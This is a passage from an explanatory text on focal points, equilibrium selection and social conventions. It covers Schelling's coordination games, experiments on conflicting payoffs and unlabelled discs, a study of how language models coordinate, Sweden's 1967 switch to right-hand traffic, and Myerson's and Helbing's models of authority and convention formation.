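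A more modest reply is that salience matters as evidence of what people will do. If some people choose the salient option without thinking, others have a reason to choose it too. Suppose a share w of the people Ana might meet choose the salient gate out of five, and the rest spread evenly across all five. Her chance of a match is w + (1 − w)/5 at the salient gate and (1 − w)/5 at any other, so the salient gate is better for any w above zero. Gilbert could accept this argument, since Ana's reason comes from how people behave and not from salience itself. Precedent, which matters for conventions, raises a similar question.

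In one of Schelling's games, a player proposed the letter R before the organiser cut off communication, and most people on both sides then chose R. Schelling's practical argument for R was that the two players could not hope to agree on any other letter. This is a good reason to choose R if the alternative is to pick at random, but it doesn't explain why the other player would see it the same way.

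### When the players want different things

Schelling believed focal points would also work when the players disagree about which equilibrium is best, as long as both care more about matching than about getting their way. He tested this with another version of heads or tails. If both players said heads, A got $3 and B got $2. If both said tails, the amounts were reversed. If their answers differed, neither got anything. Sixteen of 22 A's and 15 of 22 B's chose heads.

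Schelling observed that the players did substantially better together than if they had chosen at random, which would have earned each $1.25 on average. An A and a B drawn at random from his sample would have matched 58% of the time, down from 75% when the players had no conflict. The A's would have averaged $1.66 and the B's $1.25, so only the A's would have gained over random play. Still, given what the A's chose, each B did better by saying heads than tails.

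Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich published a much less favourable result in 2008. *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) reports their finding that in two-option games, a difference of as little as 2% between the payoffs for matching made people match less often than they would have by choosing at random.

This is surprising because such a small difference barely affects incentives. Suppose Ana gets $5.10 if they meet at the north gate and $5.00 if they meet at the south gate. She should go south if she thinks Ben will go south with probability above 5.10/10.10, or about 50.5%. With equal payoffs the threshold would be 50%. If nearly everyone went to the salient gate when the payoffs were equal, moving the threshold by half a percentage point should make no difference. The unequal payoffs must have changed what players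 expected each other to do.

Crawford and colleagues explain this with a version of level-k theory. Suppose that Ben's payoffs are the reverse of Ana's, so that he would rather meet at the south gate. If level-0 players lean towards the gate that pays them more, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A level-1 Ana expects Ben to go south, so she goes south. A level-1 Ben expects her to go north, so he goes north. They miss each other.
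2. A level-2 Ana expects a level-1 Ben, so she goes north. A level-2 Ben goes south for the same reason. They miss each other too.
3. A level-1 player and a level-2 player do meet, because the level-2 player has predicted the other correctly.

If a share x of the players are at level 1 and the rest at level 2, a pair meets with probability 2x(1 − x). This is at most 1/2, and with 70% at level 1 it is 0.42. The names of the gates don't affect the players' reasoning. In Crawford and colleagues' model, labels only break ties between options with equal payoffs, so focal points matter only in games without any conflict.

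Isoni and colleagues consider this too extreme. They support their view with two games from Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden's *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (2017). In each game, two players try to choose the same option out of three, and no option has a salient label.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Share choosing option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
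| Equal third option | 10, 9 | 9, 10 | 9, 9 | 69% |
| Worse third option | 10, 9 | 9, 10 | 9, 8 | 5.6% |

If level-0 players choose at random, a level-1 player chooses the option that pays them 10, a level-2 player chooses the one that pays the other player 10, and nobody above level 0 chooses option 3. A team reasoner chooses option 3 because it is unique. Options 1 and 2 are mirror images, so players who aim for one of them have no way to agree on which.

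Level-k theory therefore correctly predicts only the second game, and team reasoning only the first. Faillo and colleagues found that people are more likely to reason as a team when the team's best option also gives more equal payoffs, and less likely when another equilibrium would be better for both players. In the second game, option 3 gives both players less than option 1, which may be why so few people chose it.

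Labels can help even when interests conflict. In 2013, Isoni, Poulsen, Sugden and Kei Tsutsui showed that players in games about claiming discs on a table coordinated significantly better when there was a useful cue, such as one disc lying closer to each player, though conflict still reduced their success. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *Focal points in pure coordination games*, had already found that people use closeness to coordinate. In 2018, Jonas van Elten and Stefan Penczynski found more level-k reasoning in games with conflict and more team reasoning in games without it.

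In a 2019 experiment, Isoni and colleagues tested whether conflicts of interest would harm coordination less if people knew less about them. Each player had a base on a nine-by-nine grid that contained two discs. One disc was worth slightly more to a player than the other, for example £11 instead of £10, and neither player earned anything if both claimed the same disc. Their interests conflicted when the same disc was worth more to both. In some games one disc lay nearer to each base, and in others both discs were equally far from both bases, so position gave little help.

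In the experiment's three conditions, players knew everybody's payoffs, only their own, or nobody's exact payoffs. Players who knew only their own payoffs did no better, and perhaps slightly worse, than players who knew that they were in conflict. Isoni and colleagues had expected them to do better, because they couldn't tell whether there was a conflict. These players seem to have found it hard to ignore their own payoffs, even though knowing them could not help them match. Players who knew no exact payoffs benefited more from the cue, but they still did worse than players who knew that they had no conflict.

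A focal point is therefore easy to disturb. A difference in money too small to matter to anyone can still draw attention away from the label, and this seems to happen even when each player sees only half of the difference.

### Language models and the same questions

Aharon and colleagues put Bardsley and colleagues' 28 questions to more than 20 language models. They asked each question 90 times, 30 for each of three random orders of the options. They told the models to pick, guess or coordinate as before, except that the partner was now another language model. The main analysis covers seven models whose weights anyone can download: three Llama models from Meta, two Qwen models from Alibaba and two GPT-oss models from OpenAI. All seven date from 2024 or 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

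| | Humans | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

On these normalised indices, the models score as well as people or better. With all seven models pooled, however, people were clearly ahead in Nottingham when trying to match. The models also gained far less from trying. In Nottingham, people's score rose by 0.98 between "pick" and "coordinate", compared with 0.29 for Llama and 0.15 for Qwen. Much of the models' success comes from giving similar answers whatever the instruction.

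Part of the models' success may not involve focal points. The models often chose the first option on the list, reasoning that another model would do the same. If a question with five options were shown in three orders, each starting with a different option, a model that always chose the first would score about 1.6, compared with 1 for equal mixing. But the higher score would come from repeated runs that shared an order. Two players who saw the options in different orders would gain nothing from the rule.

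The models did worst where people relied on shared culture. Choosing among the five times of the week, the models mostly split between two answers, while people chose Saturday night. When told to think like someone from Nottingham, the models almost always chose Saturday night too, and their normalised index under "coordinate" rose to 4.74 out of 5.

This did not work every time. In a question that offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, most people who were trying to match chose Florida. The models tended to choose the first option, and the cultural instruction didn't help. When told to choose the option most unlike the others, nearly all of them chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. The models then matched each other about as well as people did under "coordinate", with an index of 2.86 against 2.88 for people, but they chose a different place, so a person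 and a model would usually have failed to match.

One question offered five prizes to choose from: champagne, chocolate, money, nothing and a trophy. People trying to match overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly less than the 2.80 they scored when picking without trying to match.

Aharon and colleagues ran the two GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning settings and found that more reasoning brought no clear improvement and sometimes made results worse. The larger model often wrote a long analysis and then fell back on an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option. When reasoning, models also found clues that few people would think of. Asked to choose among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models preferred 1979 because it is the only prime number. With the cultural instruction and high reasoning, the larger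 GPT-oss model often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the English football league. People who were guessing a partner's choice mostly chose 2000.

Schelling's work suggests why this happens. A focal point has to be the clue that both players notice, and someone who thinks for longer can find more clues without learning which one the other player has in mind. The extra details in his tax problem had a similar effect on people. Aharon and colleagues did not test this interpretation directly, and they cite earlier work suggesting that people coordinate better when they reason more.

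They also tried a disc game similar to the one Isoni and colleagues used, in which two players lose money if they disagree about who gets a disc. When the larger GPT-oss model played one side against recorded human choices, the pair earned about 61 in total, compared with about 51 for two people. A fixed rule that gave each disc to the nearest player earned more, between 66 and 76 depending on which side used it. Here too, more reasoning didn't improve the results, though the larger model did much better than the smaller one.

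The most relevant result for a person paired with a model comes from pooling the answers of people and the larger GPT-oss model and measuring how often two randomly chosen answers match. In Nottingham, with the "coordinate" instruction, the normalised index for this pool was 0.87 lower than for people alone. With the cultural instruction it was still 0.49 lower, even though that instruction had made the models match each other at least as well as people did.

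## Two players and identical, unlabelled options

Players who find a focal point rely on a label that both can see. Suppose there is no such label. An experimenter lays out n identical discs for Ana, who points to one, then shuffles them and lays them out for Ben, who also points to one. Each player gets 1 if they pointed to the same disc and 0 if they didn't. A rule like "take the one on the left" doesn't help, because Ana's left-hand disc could be anywhere in Ben's layout.

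The game still has many equilibria. If Ben always points to one particular disc, Ana does best by pointing to it too. If Ben picks with equal odds within some group of discs, Ana can do no better than to do the same. Every group of one or more discs therefore gives an equilibrium, so n discs give 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria, or seven when there are three discs.

| Discs that both players use | Number of equilibria | Chance of a match |
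|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | 1 |
| Two | 3 | 1/2 |
| All three | 1 | 1/3 |

Anyone who wished Ana and Ben well would want them in the top row, but would have no way to tell them which disc to choose.

### Why a solution should ignore names

Van Damme traces the theory that Harsanyi and Selten set out in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* to three postulates. The theory must recommend a single strategy to each player, nobody may gain by departing from the recommendation, and it must apply whatever the context. By the last postulate, the solution can depend only on the game's mathematical structure, which doesn't include the names of players or strategies. For the discs, this forces equal mixing:

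1. List the discs in some order and write down the payoff table. It has 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else. Suppose the theory has Ana choose the first disc on the list with probability p₁, the second with probability p₂, and so on.
2. Swap the first two discs on the list and write the table again. It is the same table, number for number.
3. Because the theory depends only on the table, it again gives probability p₁ to whichever disc is first on the list. That is now the disc that used to be second, which had probability p₂. So p₁ = p₂.
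4. The same argument works for any pair of discs, so each has probability 1/n. It works for Ben as well.
5. This is an equilibrium, because if Ben mixes equally, every disc gives Ana the same chance of a match.

The two players therefore match with probability 1/n. Agreement is less likely with more players. Four people choosing among four discs all agree one time in 64, so if agreement paid $12 each, each could expect about 19 cents.

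Alós–Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008), in *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points*, make a practical case for the requirement. They imagine that each player asks a different game theory consultant for advice. Ana's and Ben's consultants both write down the table and label the discs A, B, C and D, but they may give the letter A to different discs. If both consultants say "choose A", the players match only by luck. With four indistinguishable discs, the only advice that means the same thing to both players is to choose each with probability 1/4. The top row of the table contains better equilibria, but no advice could lead the players to one of them.

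Harsanyi and Selten's requirement also prevents circular reasoning. A theory meant to explain what rational players expect of each other would assume part of its answer if it took those expectations from local custom.

The main objection is that the requirement discards information that people use. Choosing heads or tails has the same payoff table as choosing between two identical discs, so the theory predicts a match half the time in both. In Mehta and colleagues' experiment, two people trying to choose the same side of a coin would have matched about 77% of the time. The prediction is right for the discs but wrong for the coin because the players share names for the sides of a coin, and those names aren't in the table.

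The theory also ignores what happened before the game. Suppose, in an example like one van Damme discusses, that Ana can either take a sure payoff of 2 or play a game with Ben. If both choose her favourite option, she gets 3 and he gets 1. If both choose his, the payoffs are reversed, and if they fail to match, both get nothing. Since their positions in that game are mirror images, they randomise under Harsanyi and Selten's theory, and each gets 3/4 on average. Ana should therefore take the 2. If she plays anyway, Ben must conclude, under the theory, that she made a mistake. He might more naturally think that she gave up 2 because she hopes to get 3, and so choose her favourite option. Van Damme regards both ways of thinking as coherent but incompatible.

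### Playing again with the same discs

The history of play can help players tell unlabelled options apart. Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, study players who have the same preferences and face the same coordination game repeatedly. In the version with no common labels, players must treat options alike until the history of play distinguishes them. Players in indistinguishable positions must also follow the same strategy. Haller and Crawford call strategies that meet these conditions attainable, and ask which of them are best.

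Suppose Ana and Ben play many rounds with the same two discs, and after each round both learn which disc each of them chose. In round 1 they match with probability 1/2. If they miss, Ana knows which disc was hers and which was Ben's, and so does he, but neither disc is special in a way that they share. They can share only a rule such as "keep your own disc with probability q". They match if one keeps and the other switches, which has probability 2q(1 − q). This is at most 1/2, when q is 1/2, so a miss leaves them no better off than before. The first match comes in round k with probability (1/2)ᵏ, and the average is

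1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 + … = 2

With three discs, the players match in round 1 with probability only 1/3. But a miss leaves exactly one disc untouched. If both then choose it, they are certain to match by round 2, and the average round of the first match is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3. Haller and Crawford propose these rules, as Goyal and Janssen (1996) restate them in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*. With four discs, a miss leaves two used and two untouched, so the players can again match with probability at most 1/2 in the next round.

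| Number of discs | Match in round 1 | Match in the round after a miss | Average round of first match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 5/3 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 5/2 |

So a third disc makes a single round harder but can help players who meet repeatedly, if they are patient enough. Let δ be the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now, and let matching in every round be worth 1. Two discs are then worth 1/(2 − δ) and three are worth (1 + 2δ)/3, so three are better whenever δ is between 1/2 and 1.

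Repeated play can also turn a series of separate coin tosses into an equal-odds choice between equilibria. If the players keep randomising until they match and then stay put, they are almost certain to end up at one of the two pure equilibria, and each is equally likely. With three discs, each likewise ends up as the shared choice with probability 1/9 + 2/9 = 1/3. The odds are equal because the players treat the discs alike at every step.

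Goyal and Janssen object to the idea that players should stay put after a match. Once Ana and Ben have matched on one of two discs, they can match in every later round if both repeat their choice or if both alternate between the discs. If Ana repeats and Ben alternates, they miss in the next round. The players therefore face a new coordination problem, and Goyal and Janssen conclude that some convention must already exist for another to emerge.

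The objection doesn't apply to three discs, because after a match on one of them the other two are indistinguishable. "Switch to the other one" then no longer names a single disc, so repeating is the only perfect plan. Even this assumes that the players agree on what it means to repeat. Goyal and Janssen adapt an example by the philosopher Nelson Goodman in which one player's word for an action refers to the top option until a certain time and to the bottom option afterwards. Each player could then stick to "the same" action, fail to match, and accuse the other of having changed.

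*Learning from Failure* (Blume and Franco, 2002) applies the symmetry constraint to organisations whose members try actions separately until some combination succeeds. In *Decentralized Organizational Learning*, Blume, Franco and John Duffy later tested such a model in the laboratory and found support for its predictions about how behaviour changes with factors such as firm size.

### Who arrived first

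If two players choosing between two discs have just picked different ones, one must keep the same disc and the other must switch for them to match in the next round. Any difference between them that both know about can decide who does which, even if it doesn't affect the payoffs. If Ana arrived first, and both follow the rule that the first to arrive keeps her disc, they match by round 2, and in round 1.5 on average. Biologists and game theorists call a difference that doesn't affect the payoffs an uncorrelated asymmetry, a term that the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced in 1973.

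Knowing that Ana arrived first doesn't help the players in round 1, because it doesn't single out a disc. It helps in round 2 because they can combine it with the history to single out "the disc that the first arrival chose".

In other problems, the players already share names for the actions and only need a way to tell themselves apart. Goyal and Janssen mention a phone call that gets cut off. One person should call back while the other waits, because they won't connect if both call or both wait. If each independently calls back with probability q, they get through with probability 2q(1 − q), which is again at most 1/2. The rule "whoever made the call calls again" raises this to 1.

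The opposite rule, that the person who received the call should ring back, would work equally well. Because the players have different roles, success is guaranteed if both follow the same rule, but they still need a reason to expect the same one. Animals competing for territory are another example. The rule "the owner fights and the intruder gives way" can be stable even if owning the territory brings no advantage in a fight. The reverse rule can also be stable, though biologists consider it less plausible.

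### Frames as symmetries

Alós–Ferrer and Kuzmics define a frame as a set of observable labels attached to the options. The important feature of a frame is which options it leaves indistinguishable, and they call the resulting division of the options into groups a symmetry structure. They prove that every symmetry structure corresponds to some frame, so studying symmetry structures amounts to studying frames.

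A consultant's advice must then be a Nash equilibrium, give options in the same group the same probability, and treat indistinguishable players alike. Advice that satisfies these three axioms always exists. The table gives the best chance of a match that the axioms allow when two players choose among four discs with equal payoffs.

| What the players see | Best advice | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
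| Four identical discs | Mix over all four | 1/4 |
| Two black and two white, with a shared view that black comes first | Mix over the black discs | 1/2 |
| Two black and two white, with no shared view about the colours | Mix over all four | 1/4 |
| Three black and one white | Choose the white disc | 1 |

The players can use the single white disc even if they haven't seen these colours before, because it is the only one of its kind.

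Extra information increases the number of possible recommendations. With four identical discs there is only one, but with three black discs and a white one there are three: choose the white disc, pick a black one at random, or pick any of the four at random. Symmetry alone doesn't determine which to follow, so Alós–Ferrer and Kuzmics add a meta-norm, a general rule for ranking recommendations, such as choosing the one that is best for everybody. They define a focal point as a recommendation that satisfies the axioms and is uniquely selected by a meta-norm. They don't explain where meta-norms come from, so their account specifies which options players can't tell apart but leaves open why players favour one of those they can.

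Payoffs can also single out an option. Suppose three discs pay $12 for a match and a fourth pays $5. Players who choose at random among the three $12 discs match a third of the time and average $4. They do better if both choose the fourth disc, which gives them $5 for certain.

Researchers who trained artificial agents to cooperate with strangers faced the same problem. In 2020, Hengyuan Hu, Adam Lerer, Alexander Peysakhovich and Jakob Foerster described a game with ten levers in which two players are rewarded only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. An agent that trains with a copy of itself settles on one of the nine, but two agents that trained separately would settle on the same one only about one time in nine. The researchers' method, other-play, randomly relabels the partner's options during training in ways that leave the game unchanged.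 The agent therefore can't rely on labels and learns to pull the tenth lever.

People are less likely to choose the odd one out when the other options pay more. Alós–Ferrer and Kuzmics review experiments by Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich in which two players tried to choose the same slice of a pie from three, two coloured and one not. When every slice paid $5, 94% chose the uncoloured one. When the coloured slices paid $6 and the uncoloured one still paid $5, only 43% did, although it was still the only slice on which players could be certain to match. Choosing at random between the coloured slices would have given them an average of $3. Alós–Ferrer and Kuzmics suggest, only as an explanation after the fact, that two meta-norms may have cancelled each other out. One favours the coloured slices because they are more noticeable, and the other favours the uncoloured slice because it is the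 best recommendation for both players.

Their theory has an odd implication about combining labels. Suppose there are five discs, and the players have no shared ranking of shapes or colours. Two discs are square, two are triangular and one is round, so the round disc stands out. Now add colours:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Triangular | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Round | 0 | 0 | 1 |

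The blue disc stands out by both colour and shape, but every disc now has its own combination of the two. Alós–Ferrer and Kuzmics treat each combination as a single label, so five discs with five different labels are as indistinguishable as five identical ones. A player who considers shape and colour separately would still notice that only the round blue disc is unique in both, so the result depends on whether people treat shape and colour as one label or two.

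Symmetries can also be hard to spot. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics construct a game with six actions for each player in which certain groups of three actions look interchangeable when compared two at a time. The best advice that treats them as interchangeable gives each player an average payoff of 1. Fewer actions turn out to be interchangeable if one checks whether the whole payoff table stays the same when actions swap places. The players can then find a unique pair of actions that gives each of them a payoff of 4.

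### Plastic discs in the laboratory

Andreas Blume and Uri Gneezy studied the problem experimentally in *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* (2000). They used plastic discs whose two sides looked the same, each divided into equal sectors. Two players each chose a sector, and the experimenters marked the chosen sectors on both sides. The players then chose again and earned 10 guilders each if they picked the same sector.

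With three sectors, a first-round miss left one unmarked sector, as in Haller and Crawford's rule, and players often chose it. With nine sectors, a miss also left a unique solution, but no participant chose it. The seven unmarked sectors lie in two stretches around the circle, one with an odd number of sectors and the other with an even number, so only the odd stretch has a middle sector. For example, if the stretches have two and five sectors, the solution is the middle of the five.

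Players may have failed to see the special sector, or they may have seen it and doubted that their partner would. To separate these explanations, Blume and Gneezy (2010), in *Cognitive forward induction and coordination without common knowledge*, had some people play alone and others with a partner. Their disc had five sectors, two black and three white, and one white sector was always distinct. It lay between the black sectors if they were apart and opposite them if they were side by side. A person playing alone chose a sector, the experimenter rotated and perhaps flipped the disc, and the person tried to choose the same sector again. Each match earned 20 shekels. The table gives the number of people who chose the distinct sector on their first try.

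| | Black sectors apart | Black sectors side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Playing against oneself | 17 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Playing with a partner | 11 of 30 | 4 of 30 |

Both explanations seem to be partly right. Many people didn't find the distinct sector even when they only had to agree with themselves. Fewer people chose it with a partner than alone, which suggests that some saw it but doubted their partner would. Neither difference is statistically significant on these numbers alone (p = 0.06 and p = 0.17). For the disc with separated black sectors, the evidence becomes strong when Blume and Gneezy add 80 people from another part of the experiment who did essentially the same task with a partner. Of those, 18 chose the distinct sector, 56 chose a black one and 6 chose another white one.

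Given those choices, the clever answer was a mistake, because a player who picked the distinct sector would have matched one of the 80 only about 23% of the time (18/80). A player who picked a black sector would have matched 35% of the time, since 70% of the players chose black and half of those would have chosen the same black sector. Two people drawn at random from the 80 would have matched about 29% of the time. The rate would have been 20% if everybody had picked among all the sectors with equal odds, 50% if everybody had chosen black, and 100% if everybody had chosen the distinct sector.

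Playing alone first changed this. Of the 30 people who had just played against themselves on the disc with separated black sectors, 24 chose the distinct sector when they played with a partner, without any feedback in between. Blume and Gneezy think that taking both roles may help people see the problem from the other player's point of view.

They also tested whether players can learn something from a partner's decision to play, which Harsanyi and Selten's theory rules out. Some participants could take an outside option instead of playing with the disc. It paid at least as much as players would average in the equilibrium where both pick black sectors, but less than a sure match on the distinct sector. Playing therefore made sense mainly for someone who had spotted the distinct sector and hoped the partner would realize this. People whose partners had chosen to play picked the distinct sector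 more often than people in the version where nobody had a choice.

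## The side of the road and the name of a thing: conventions

When a phone call drops, the rule "the caller rings back" works if both people follow it, and so does "the person who was called rings back". In a town where the caller has always rung back, people can easily choose between the two because they expect others to go on as before. A convention is an equilibrium of this kind, which people keep to because they expect others to, although another would also have worked.

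Driving is the standard example of a convention. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, so their payoffs have the same form as Ana and Ben's at the two gates. But Ana and Ben meet once, while a driver meets thousands of others and knows how the earlier meetings went.

### Hume's rowers and Lewis's definition

The Scottish philosopher David Hume described the idea in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Two men in a rowing boat must pull their oars together, and any shared rhythm will do. Hume wrote that they settle on one "tho' they have never given promises to each other". He thought property, money and languages arose in the same way, as people learned from experience to rely on one another.

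The philosopher David Lewis turned this into a definition in *Convention* (1969), drawing on Schelling's coordination games. Slightly simplified, a pattern of behaviour R is a convention in some group and some recurring situation if the following things are true, and it is common knowledge in the group that they are:

1. Almost everyone follows R.
2. Almost everyone expects almost everyone else to follow R.
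3. Almost everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. Almost everyone wants any further person to follow R, as long as almost everyone does.
5. There is another pattern, incompatible with R, that almost everyone would want any further person to follow if almost everyone followed it.

Driving on the left in Britain meets all five conditions. Wearing a coat in winter does not, because people would wear one whatever others did. The fourth condition is stricter than Nash equilibrium, because it also requires drivers to want the oncoming driver to keep to the usual side.

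Something is common knowledge, roughly, if everyone has reason to believe it, everyone has reason to believe that everyone else does, and so on. This matters because a driver who knows the rule but doubts that the oncoming driver knows it may swerve the wrong way.

Lewis took his example of the dropped phone call from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. Residents came to expect the original caller to ring back, and each time a caller did so, people had more reason to expect it the next time. Lewis treated precedent as a kind of salience, because the option that worked before stands out, even if people first chose it by accident.

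### Whether precedent is a reason

Gilbert's objection to focal points, that standing out gives a rational player no reason to choose an option, applies to precedent too. Suppose Ana has rung Ben twenty times, the line has dropped each time, and she has always rung back. Swapping roles from now on would work just as well. Gilbert denies that rationality alone lets them infer from those calls what each will do next.

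The record also fits more than one rule. If Ana is older than Ben, "the caller rings back" and "the older person rings back" both fit all twenty calls, but they give different answers the first time Ben calls Ana. Lewis knew that people could extend any precedent in countless ways.

Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden offered a reply in 2003, in a reconstruction of Lewis's theory. They pointed out that Lewis had not defined common knowledge as an endless list of beliefs in people's heads. He had defined it by what people have reason to believe, and it can grow out of a single public fact:

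1. Everyone in Oberlin has reason to believe that callers have rung back in the past.
2. That fact gives each of them reason to believe that the others have seen it too.
3. It also gives each of them reason to believe that callers will ring back next time.
4. If they all have reason to believe that the others draw conclusions in the same way, each has reason to believe that the others expect callers to ring back, that the others expect others to expect it, and so on.

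The fourth step requires people to share habits of generalising from the past, and nothing in the payoffs makes them do so. The reply therefore accepts part of Gilbert's objection, that rationality alone doesn't lead people to follow precedent. But rational people who know that they generalise alike have a good reason to follow it.

### Sweden changes sides

Lewis's fifth condition is that another pattern would also have served, and Sweden has driven on both sides of the road. Swedes drove on the left until 3 September 1967, although there were good reasons to prefer the right. All of Sweden's neighbours drove on the right, and about 5 million vehicles a year crossed the borders with Norway and Finland. More than 90% of Swedish drivers had cars with the steering wheel on the left, which suits right-hand traffic because the driver can see past the car in front when overtaking.

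Even if driving on the right is slightly better, a driver has no reason to switch alone. Suppose that passing safely is worth 1 on the left and 1.1 on the right, while a head-on meeting is worth 0. A driver who expects a share q of the others to be on the right should join them if 1.1q is greater than 1 − q, which means q above 47.6%. If a head-on meeting is worth −100 instead, the threshold rises to 49.98%. The worse the collisions, the less the advantage of the better side matters, so drivers can remain on the left even if they would all prefer the right. They can't switch a few at a time, because about half of them must be ready to switch before it makes sense for anyone to do so.

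Swedish voters rejected a switch to driving on the right in a non-binding referendum in October 1955. On a turnout of 53%, 83% chose to stay on the left and 15.5% chose the right. Parliament approved the change anyway in May 1963. By then the number of cars had tripled from 500,000 to 1.5 million, and each year of delay would have made the switch more expensive.

The government then had four years to make sure everyone changed at the same moment. It ran an education programme, and a logo for the day appeared on milk cartons and underwear. The publicity told drivers the date and also gave them the common knowledge that Lewis's definition requires, because a driver who saw the logo on a milk carton knew that other drivers had seen it too.

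Most traffic had to stay off the roads from 1 a.m. to 6 a.m. that Sunday, and for longer in Stockholm and Malmö. Anyone still driving had to stop at 4:50 a.m., move carefully to the right-hand side and wait there until 5 a.m. Workers removed or replaced some 350,000 signs, and garages fitted about 8,000 older buses with doors on both sides.

Police recorded 157 minor accidents that day, 32 of them with injuries. There were 125 on the Monday, compared with 130 to 198 on earlier Mondays. Drivers seem to have been unusually careful for a while, but accident rates had returned to their old level by 1969. The new convention held from the first morning, because once nearly everyone was on the right, no driver could gain by going back to the left.

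The American administration moved Okinawa's traffic to the right side of the road in 1945, and the prefecture went back to the left on 30 July 1978, six years after its return to Japan. An international treaty requires each country to use one side throughout.

Today 165 countries and territories drive on the right and 75 on the left. These 240 outcomes are not independent, because many countries that drive on the left belonged to the British Empire, and some countries, like Sweden, changed sides to match their neighbours. The figures therefore don't show that the right was more than twice as likely to be chosen.

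### Authority and justice

Parliament could move Swedish drivers to the other side of the road because each driver expected the others to obey. Myerson argues in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* that authority and justice often work this way, by selecting one equilibrium among several.

He takes up the economist Kaushik Basu's question of why a visitor pays a taxi driver at the end of the ride, on an empty street in a city she'll never see again. One answer is that the driver would fight for the money. But the driver could also threaten a pedestrian who never took the taxi, and drivers don't usually do that.

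Myerson models both encounters with the same game. A $20 note lies on the ground between two people, and each either claims it or leaves. If both claim it, each loses $1 in the quarrel. The driver's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Other person claims | Other person leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Driver claims | −1, −1 | 20, 0 |
| Driver leaves | 0, 20 | 0, 0 |

In each of the two pure equilibria, one person claims and the other leaves. In a third equilibrium, each leaves with probability 1/21. If they can go on quarrelling, and each leaves with that probability every minute, the dispute on average lasts 9.76 minutes and uses up everything they might have won, so each expects to gain nothing.

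If the note is the fare, both people understand that it belongs to the driver, so the passenger leaves it. If a pedestrian dropped it, both understand that it belongs to her, so the driver leaves it. The payoffs are the same in both cases. Each person only needs to expect the other to act on the same idea of what is just, even if neither cares about justice. But such shared expectations can also support unjust arrangements. Myerson notes that if everyone expects a bully to claim everything, people do best to give way, and a whole class system can last for the same reason.

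An arbitrator could also settle the matter by tossing a coin and telling one person to claim and the other to leave. This is equal-odds selection, and it gives each person $10 on average. It fails if the loser can demand another toss. Myerson suggests that some societies consult oracles for this reason, because a loser who believes that a spirit answers each question only once can't ask for another answer.

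In Myerson's island example, a leader can announce who claims what, and almost any way of choosing the leader will work, including a chess tournament. But the islanders must share an understanding of who the leader is, and reaching that understanding is itself a problem of choosing among equilibria. Myerson accepts this and treats a political system as one equilibrium of a larger game.

Myerson uses a different game to show the limit of a leader's power over expectations. Players wearing name tags each write down one name, and if all the names match, everyone gets $100 and the person named gets $200. A stranger who puts a crown on one player's head can lead everyone to write that player's name. But if players instead get $100 each time anyone writes their own name, everyone writes their own, whoever wears the crown. An authority can select among equilibria but can't keep people at an outcome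 that isn't one. Sweden's parliament could move drivers from left to right because both were equilibria.

### How a convention can form without a leader

People pass each other on a particular side of the pavement by habit rather than by law. In *Microscopic Foundation of Stochastic Game Dynamical Equations*, the physicist Helbing models how such habits could arise between two equally good options. Everyone gets a basic payoff B, plus a bonus A for using the same option as the person they meet. Let p be the share of people using option 1.

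A user of option 1 averages B + Ap and a user of option 2 averages B + A(1 − p), so option 1 is ahead by A(2p − 1). When users of different options meet, the one doing worse may copy the other, and is more likely to do so when the gap is larger. If ν measures how often people meet, copying changes p at the rate νAp(1 − p)(2p − 1).

People also switch at random, each at a rate W, for instance because they are experimenting. This changes p at the rate W(1 − p) − Wp, which equals −W(2p − 1). Adding the two effects gives

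dp/dt = (2p − 1)[νAp(1 − p) − W]

The share stays constant if either factor is zero. The first is zero at p = 1/2, where copying favours neither option. The second is zero when p(1 − p) = W/(νA). Since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, this has a solution away from 1/2 only if W/(νA) is below 1/4. There are then two solutions, which mirror each other:

p = (1 ± √κ)/2, where κ = 1 − 4W/(νA)

| W/(νA) | κ | Possible lasting shares of option 1 |
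|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 0 or less | 50% |
| 0.21 | 0.16 | 70% or 30% |
| 0.16 | 0.36 | 80% or 20% |
| 0.09 | 0.64 | 90% or 10% |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 99% or 1% |

In the row with W/(νA) = 0.09, if 60% of people use option 1, p(1 − p) is 0.24, so copying outweighs random switching and the share grows. If 95% use it, p(1 − p) is only 0.0475, so the share falls back towards 90%. An even split is still an equilibrium, but any small departure from it grows, as with the ball on the hilltop.

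The equation always gives the same result from the same starting point, so it can't give the odds of each outcome. For those, Helbing calculates the probabilities for a finite group, with 40 people as an example. When people often switch at random, the group most likely stays near an even split of 20 and 20. When they switch at random less often, a clear majority probably settles on one option, with equal odds for each. Each option's average share over many such groups is still 50%, although hardly any group is near an even split.

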